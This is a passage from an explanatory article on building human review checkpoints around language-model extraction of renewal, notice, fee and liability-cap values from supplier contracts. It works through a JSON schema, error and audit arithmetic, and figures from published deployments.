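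Reviewers also need a way to tell which answers are wrong. Jarmak cites a research review by Fok and Weld, who found that explanations rarely made people and AI together perform better than either alone unless the explanations helped the person verify the answer. In contract work, a lawyer who knows the company's insurance policy can correct a verdict on the liability cap that the model reached without that information, but a lawyer who sees only the model's summary has nothing else to check the verdict against.

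### Signing without being able to check

Suppose a lawyer has to approve 200 liability caps in three hours, which leaves 54 seconds for each, and the screen shows the model's verdict but not the contract. The log will contain 200 approvals by a named lawyer, but they provide almost no evidence that the caps are acceptable.

Jarmak argues that naming a decision owner who can't reject the work, ask for evidence or narrow its scope "assigns accountability without control". A rejection also has to stop the action in practice. Jarmak built a queue to hold actions for human approval, then found in an audit that some scripts let actions run when a required component was missing. The remedy is to send a real rejection through the system and confirm that it blocks the action.

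It seems unfair to blame the lawyer for errors that nobody could have found under those conditions. Most of the responsibility lies with whoever set the workload and deadline and chose what the screen showed. A lawyer who had the clause, enough time and the power to refuse, but approved without looking, is more to blame. Reid and colleagues recommend assigning accountability in advance, for example to system owners or to the people responsible for particular controls, so that it doesn't depend on finding one decisive mistake afterwards. Even then, the person who signed may still be legally liable.

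The approval record should therefore include what the reviewer saw and how long the review took. The review screen should also have a "could not check" button that holds the action and sends the case to someone with the missing document or more time. If reviewers use it often, the company has evidence that its checkpoint isn't working, which a log of 200 approvals would not have shown.

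## A complete wrapper worked through with numbers

This section runs the supplier contract through the whole wrapper. The contract, counts and prices are illustrative, except for figures taken from a named study.

The company wants four values from each contract: the renewal date, the notice period, the annual fee and the liability cap. Code calculates the last day to cancel and compares the cap with a written rule.

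### The schema

This is the part of the schema for the notice period:

```json
"notice_period": {
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
    "quotation": { "type": ["string", "null"] },
    "clause":    { "type": ["string", "null"] },
    "status":    { "enum": ["found", "not stated", "unclear"] },
    "amount":    { "type": ["integer", "null"] },
    "unit":      { "enum": ["days", "months", "years", null] }
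  },
  "required": ["quotation", "clause", "status", "amount", "unit"],
  "additionalProperties": false
}
```

The other three values follow the same pattern. The quotation comes before the value it supports, and null means the clause is missing. *ContractEval* (2025), a test of how well models find risky clauses, similarly lets models answer "No related clause" when nothing fits.

The schema still accepts a record with "found" and an empty amount, so code has to reject it. The schema has no field for the last day to cancel or for whether the cap is acceptable, because the model doesn't decide either.

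### From the file to a signature

| Step | Done by | Acceptance test | If the test fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Split the file and its annexes into numbered clauses | Code | The clauses together contain all the text | A person supplies a better copy |
| 2. Select clauses on renewal, notice, fees and liability | Model | The selection includes every clause with a word such as "renew" or "notice" | Code adds the missing clauses |
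| 3. Extract the four values | Model | The record fits the schema, each quotation is in its clause and contains the value, and a second model confirms what it is about | One retry for the failed fields, then checkpoint 1 |
| 4. Look for conflicts | Code | No other selected clause gives a different figure, and the fee matches last year's invoices | Checkpoint 1 |
| 5. Checkpoint 1: settle flagged values | Contract reviewer | The reviewer names the clause that decides each value | A lawyer takes the case |
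| 6. Calculate the last day to cancel and apply the cap rule | Code | The inputs are complete and the cap meets the rule | Checkpoint 2 |
| 7. Checkpoint 2: decide on the cap | Lawyer | The lawyer signs a decision and gives a reason | The record stays on hold |

Suppose the contract renews on 1 September 2027 and clause 12.2 requires three months' notice. The model extracts three months, which passes every test in step 3. But Annex C changes the period to six months. In step 4, code finds the second period and flags the record. The reviewer sees both clauses side by side and enters six months, which moves the last day to cancel from 1 June to 1 March. Without that check, the company could have cancelled three months too late.

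The annual fee is €60,000 and the liability cap is €100,000. The company's rule requires a cap of at least twice the annual fee, or €120,000, so the contract goes to a lawyer. The lawyer sees the whole liability clause, the fee and the company's insurance policy, then approves or refuses the cap and signs. If the cap had met the rule, no lawyer would have looked at it, and the record would show the version of the rule and the name of the person responsible for that rule.

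*Who Fails Where?* (2026) supports this division of labour. It compared three small models with human readers on 49 ultrasound reports and found that they made different kinds of error. It recommends code for mechanical errors and people for fields that depend on meaning.

### What happens to 1,000 contracts

All 1,000 records fit the schema, but 120 contain a wrong value. The checks flag 90 of these and 44 sound records.

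| | Wrong | Sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged for review | 90 | 44 | 134 |
| Passed without review | 30 | 836 | 866 |
| All records | 120 | 880 | 1,000 |

Reviewers correct 72 (80%) of the 90 flagged errors and miss 18. Together with the 30 errors that the checks missed, that leaves 48 wrong records. If the reviewers rush and catch only 50% of the flagged errors, they correct 45, and 75 wrong records remain.

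With *W* for the number of wrong records, *s* for the share that the checks flag and *d* for the share of flagged errors that reviewers correct,

wrong records left = *W* × (1 − *s* × *d*)

Here that is 120 × (1 − 0.75 × 0.8) = 48. The formula assumes that reviewers leave the 44 sound records alone. If they spoiled 5% of those, about two more records would be wrong.

After review, 18 of the 134 flagged records (13%) are still wrong, compared with 3.5% of the unreviewed records. The reviewed records have a higher error rate because the checks flagged the records most likely to be wrong, and reviewers left a fifth of the errors uncorrected. A user who assumes that reviewed records are the most reliable would therefore be mistaken.

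### Which improvement would help most

One way to compare the parts is to halve each part's failures in turn. The table gives the average number of wrong records left in each case.

| Change | Reviewers catch 80% | Reviewers catch 50% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48 | 75 |
| The model makes half as many errors | 24 | 37.5 |
| The checks miss half as many errors | 36 | 67.5 |
| The reviewers miss half as many errors | 39 | 52.5 |

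Halving the model's errors helps most in both cases, as long as the remaining errors are no harder to catch. This assumption may be optimistic, since stronger models' errors tend to be harder to spot.

The company should improve whichever is weaker, its checks or its reviewers. Halving the checks' misses removes *W* × *d* × (1 − *s*) / 2 wrong records, and halving the reviewers' misses removes *W* × *s* × (1 − *d*) / 2. The first amount is larger when *d* is greater than *s*. The company should therefore improve its checks if its reviewers are careful, and the review if they are hurried.

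Reducing the initial errors doesn't necessarily require a different model. In *MADP*, Gosmar and Zenezini (2026) tested a production invoice system on 100 documents, adding one part of the system at a time.

| System | Documents with every required field right |
|---|---|
| Model reads the PDF directly | 60.0% |
| With a classifier for supplier and document type | 65.0% |
| With a splitter for files that hold several documents | 72.5% |
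| With a parser that turns the page layout into structured text | 90.0% |
| With automated checks | 92.5% |
| With human corrections | 98.5% |

The parser added 17.5 points, the largest gain. People then removed 80% of the errors that remained after the automated checks. The sample is small, and each part's gain depends on when it was added, since later parts have fewer errors left to fix. Still, the results suggest checking how the wrapper parses annexes and tables before paying for a stronger model.

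The checks could also be improved. *Perception, Layout, and Validation* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026), from the bank OCBC, scores each extracted value by combining three kinds of evidence: whether the print is legible, whether the value is where that field usually appears, and whether it passes content rules and matches a second model's answer. On public sets of invoices and order forms, 49% to 72% of fields could be approved automatically with errors in at most 10% of those approved. With the models' own confidence, only 0.1% to 7.0% could be. A 10% error rate would be far too high for cancellation dates, but the same scores could be used to choose which records a person sees.

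Reviewing all 1,000 records would leave only 24 wrong if reviewers still caught 80% of errors. But if the extra load lowered their catch rate to 50%, 60 would remain, more than the 48 left after reviewing 134 records. At the earlier prices of $6 a review and $500 an error, reviewing everything costs less overall only if the catch rate stays above about 69%. Review capacity can be a limit even when few cases need a person. *HIRA* (2026) describes a document-sorting system for regulated industries. The system sent 6.4% of 30,233 financial documents to people, and review capacity was still the main bottleneck.

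### Turning the liability judgement into a rule

The 120 errors don't include verdicts on the liability cap, because the company has no reference answer for those. Its rule supplies one:

approve if cap ≥ 2 × annual fee

Code can now check every verdict against the rule. But if 700 of the 1,000 contracts pass, the person who chose the number two for the rule has in effect judged the caps in all 700.

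The number also depends on whom its author represents. In an example from *RCBSF* (2026), a system that revises contracts, a model reviews an agreement on behalf of the provider and suggests capping liability at the fees for the previous 12 months. A second check then rejects a draft for having no cap. The provider's clause would fail this company's rule. Code can check both rules equally well, but neither check shows which cap is fair.

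Even the word "cap" needs a definition. The prompt in *LegalHalluLens* (2026) counts a clause as a cap only if it gives a maximum amount or a formula, so a clause that merely excludes some kinds of damage doesn't qualify. The paper also cites this definition as evidence that a model's training can override explicit instructions, so defining a term in the prompt doesn't ensure that the model follows the definition.

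The rule fails on contracts that its author didn't foresee:

| Contract | Result under the rule | What the author missed |
|---|---|---|
| A free pilot with a cap of zero | Approved | Twice nothing is nothing |
| A cap equal to the fees paid in the 24 months before a claim | Approved as two years' fees | In the third month, the company has paid only three months' fees |
| A high cap in a clause that excludes loss of data | Approved | The most likely loss isn't covered |
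| No cap at all | No number to compare | Unlimited supplier liability usually favours the customer |

Exceptions can also work in the customer's favour. *SproutRAG* (2026), a study of searching long documents, uses a clause that caps liability at 12 months' fees and lists exceptions, such as indemnification, in a later sentence. A system that retrieves only the sentence with the amount misses the exceptions. According to *The Institutional Window* (2026), an analysis of liability rules, some legal systems void an unlawful cap instead of adjusting it, so a cap that looks too low might have no effect, leaving the supplier fully liable.

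The company can limit the damage by having code apply the rule only to fixed caps in contracts with a positive fee, a familiar governing law and no unusual exclusions. Everything else would go to the lawyer. Someone still has to decide which exclusions count as unusual, and that list will grow as lawyers find new failures.

To find those failures, lawyers should judge a random sample of the approved caps without seeing the rule's result. Some disagreement near the threshold is normal. In a test on insurance claims, *Leveraging LLMs for Unstructured Claims Data Analysis* (2026) found that about 60% of reviewers' disagreements were between adjacent categories, such as moderate and major severity. If a lawyer would refuse a cap of five times the fee, that disagreement is more informative, because the rule probably leaves something out.

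### Measuring the finished system

In a real system, nobody knows that 48 records are wrong, because the true values are known only for contracts that somebody has read carefully. The company has to estimate the errors, and it should report them separately from schema validity. In this example, a complete report would contain these figures:

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Schema-valid records | 1,000 / 1,000 | 100% |
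| Wrong-valid records before review | 120 / 1,000 | 12% |
| Wrong records among those passed without review | 30 / 866 | 3.5% |
| Wrong records among those reviewed | 18 / 134 | 13% |
| Wrong records at the end | 48 / 1,000 | 4.8% |
| Sound records flagged | 44 / 880 | 5% |

A dashboard with only the first row would show a perfect system.

The third row comes from an audit of records that passed without review. The company draws a random sample, and an auditor fills in the values from each contract before seeing the model's record. The reviewed records need a separate sample because their error rate is so different.

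The company can measure the checks as well as the reviewers by also planting errors before step 3's tests. Editing finished records tests whether the wrapper detects misread values. For harder cases that test whether it detects conflicting clauses, the company could plant flaws in the contracts themselves. *Better Call CLAUSE* (2025) used a model to insert thousands of such flaws into real US commercial contracts.

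#### What a clean audit proves

Suppose an audit of 300 passed records finds no errors. If the true error rate is *q*, each randomly chosen record is right with probability 1 − *q*, so all 300 are right with probability (1 − *q*)³⁰⁰. The upper limit is the rate at which such a clean result would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − *q*)³⁰⁰ = 0.05

*q* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) = 0.0099

The company can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below about 1%. It can quickly estimate this upper limit by dividing 3 by the number of clean records, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3.

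This means that a system with a rate of 1% or more would pass such an audit less than 5% of the time, not that there is a 95% chance the rate is below 1%. *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026), which derives the same bound for false alarms in detecting AI-written text, requires the size of the audit to be fixed in advance and the items to be independent. A company that restarts its count after each error until it gets 300 clean records in a row has therefore shown very little about its system's error rate.

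In the example, 3.5% of the passed records are wrong, so an audit of 300 would find about ten errors. The 95% interval for ten errors would run from 1.6% to 6.0%. An audit of 50 would find no errors about one time in six. *Building and Auditing Chemical Datasets with LLMs* (2026) reports a real audit in which people checked 49 records that two automated graders had both accepted, and all 49 were right. By the same formula, this shows only that the error rate is below about 6%.

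It takes 299 clean records to show with 95% confidence that one group's rate is below 1%. Showing this for ten groups, with 95% confidence that all ten claims hold, takes 528 clean records from each group. *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (2026) gives the method for this second figure, which divides the allowed 5% chance of error among the groups.

An audit should also have written criteria, because otherwise its result may depend on the auditor. In *From Prompt to Variable* (2026), a study of extracting facts from financial disclosures, one model had twice accepted the same 60 records. In a fresh reading, the same model accepted 57 of them and a different model accepted 42.

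*MIMIC-Note-Extract* (2026) shows how to plan such a check for hospital discharge summaries. Its researchers froze the system first, then calculated that they needed 171 cases per section for a margin of error of at most six percentage points. Three doctors compared the extracted items with the source text and found accuracies of 92.2% to 99.8%, depending on the section. Freezing the system matters because an audit doesn't measure the accuracy of a version that engineers changed afterwards.

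#### When to repeat the audit

Lonkar treats a change to the model, prompt, schema, validation rules or review threshold as a new version that has to qualify again. Contracts in a new template or language should also trigger a review of the evidence. Staff at Stanford's hospitals rerun the test set for each automated task whenever the provider updates or retires the underlying model (Shah, Ambers and colleagues, 2026, *Adoption and Use of LLMs at an Academic Medical Center*). Rerunning a test set is quicker than doing a full audit, but the set may not resemble the newest documents.

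Even if the company changes nothing, its contracts may change. *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* (2026) handles this by subtracting an allowance for drift from the error limit. If the limit is 1% and the error rate may have risen by half a percentage point since the audit, the old audit must show a rate below 0.5%, which takes 598 records without errors instead of 299. If the rate may have risen by a full percentage point, no old audit is large enough, and the company needs fresh records.

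### Comparison with Microsoft's verification levels

Microsoft's August 2026 article *Only believe what you can validate* describes a similar design for using AI agents to document old software. In its opening example, an agent produced more than 2,500 words about one COBOL module in five minutes. The customer's experts skimmed the first lines and said the document looked good, although they had no easy way to tell which statements were wrong or what was missing.

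The article gives a table of checks, with the cost of each and what it proves. The last column below adds the nearest equivalent for contracts.

| Level | Check on the documentation | Cost | What it proves, according to Microsoft | Nearest contract check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0a | Everything it mentions exists in the code, and it covers all the code | Low | Nothing is invented or missing | Quotations are in the contract, and step 1 kept all the text |
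| 0b | It follows the agreed standards | Low | The structure is coherent | Schema validation |
| 1 | An expert confirms or corrects each rule in one module | Low | That module's rules are accurate | A lawyer checks every value in a few contracts |
| 2 | Tests based on the description run on the old system | Medium | The described behaviour matches | None |
| 3 | An expert confirms or corrects every rule, in full or in a representative sample | High | All the rules are correct | The audit of 300 records |
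| 4 | Records of real use match the documentation | High, plus running costs | The description holds in real use, including unusual cases | Comparison with later invoices and renewals |
| 5 | Software compares the documentation with the live system continuously | Very high, plus running costs | The two stay consistent | An alert when an invoice contradicts the record |

The biggest difference is at level 2, because engineers can run old software to see what it does, but there is no equivalent test of how a court would apply a contract. Later invoices can show that a contract renewed, though usually too late to cancel it.

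Some of the table's claims are too strong. A document can name a real part of the program and describe it wrongly, so level 0a doesn't rule out invention. At level 3, a sample can't prove that every rule is correct, just as 300 clean records can't rule out an error rate of almost 1%. Microsoft's author calls the table opinionated and gives no measured error rates for it.

The cost column is still worth copying because it makes a team decide how much to spend on certainty. The rule that every human check must produce a result is also worth copying. An expert who marks each extracted rule as confirmed or corrected produces a list that others can act on, and the article argues that this takes no longer than reading the whole document. The contract wrapper applies the same idea by having reviewers name the deciding clause.

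A smaller published design also requires stricter checks when the consequences are greater. *LLM-Assisted Review Prioritization for German Statutory Health Insurance Websites* (2026) has models select and review pages, then uses code to remove findings without enough evidence. The remaining findings can go into overall totals, but a public claim about a particular page or insurer first requires a documented human decision.

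### Error rates from deployed systems

The closest match to this design is a telephone agent from Hippocratic AI that fills in forms during calls with patients. Mukherjee, Sanz Ausin and colleagues describe their company's agent in *Perfecting Human-AI Interaction at Clinical Scale* (2026). Each field holds a value of a set type or stays empty. One process fills in the form during the call, and another rereads the full transcript afterwards and resolves conflicts. For high-stakes fields such as medication names, the agent also asks the patient to confirm the value.

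People then recheck every field in a random 2.5% of calls. In two periods in late 2025, they corrected 0.117% and 0.17% of fields. The share of calls with at least one corrected field was higher, at 0.58% and 0.44%, so a company should report errors per record as well as per field. Of the calls with an error, 60% involved faulty speech recognition or surrounding software, so the form-filling model was responsible for fewer than half.

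These rates are far below the 4.8% in the contract example, but the tasks differ. The agent can confirm an answer with the patient, who knows it, which isn't possible when reading a contract. The figures are also the company's own, and Mukherjee and colleagues don't report how many errors the auditors missed.

Error rates were higher in an example from public finance. Marques, Duarte and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging LLMs to Streamline the Review of Public Funding Applications*, describe a Portuguese system that handled about 80,000 claims for home energy improvements. GPT-4o extracted values from invoices and other documents, and software compared them with what the applicant had entered. The software marked matches as needing no verification and flagged mismatches for a manual check. In a test on about 7,000 fields from 200 applications, 88% of the results were accurate, and reviewers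 could skip manual checking for 76% of fields. Reviewers' productivity rose by about 20%, and the share of applicants who appealed fell from 25.8% to 20.4%, although other changes could have contributed to the fall in appeals.

Free text does much worse than fixed fields. Shah and colleagues checked each claim in 719 summaries of patient records from Stanford's system. They estimated that the average summary had 0.73 statements the record didn't support and 1.60 that contradicted it. Half of the summaries had at most one such error.

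The nearest figures for law come from an experiment on synthetic documents. *Human-on-the-Loop Orchestration for AI-Assisted Legal Discovery* (2026) reports that sending 23.7% of documents to attorneys cut its main error measure from 8.3% to 3.2%. The paper leaves tests with real attorneys and production data to future work.
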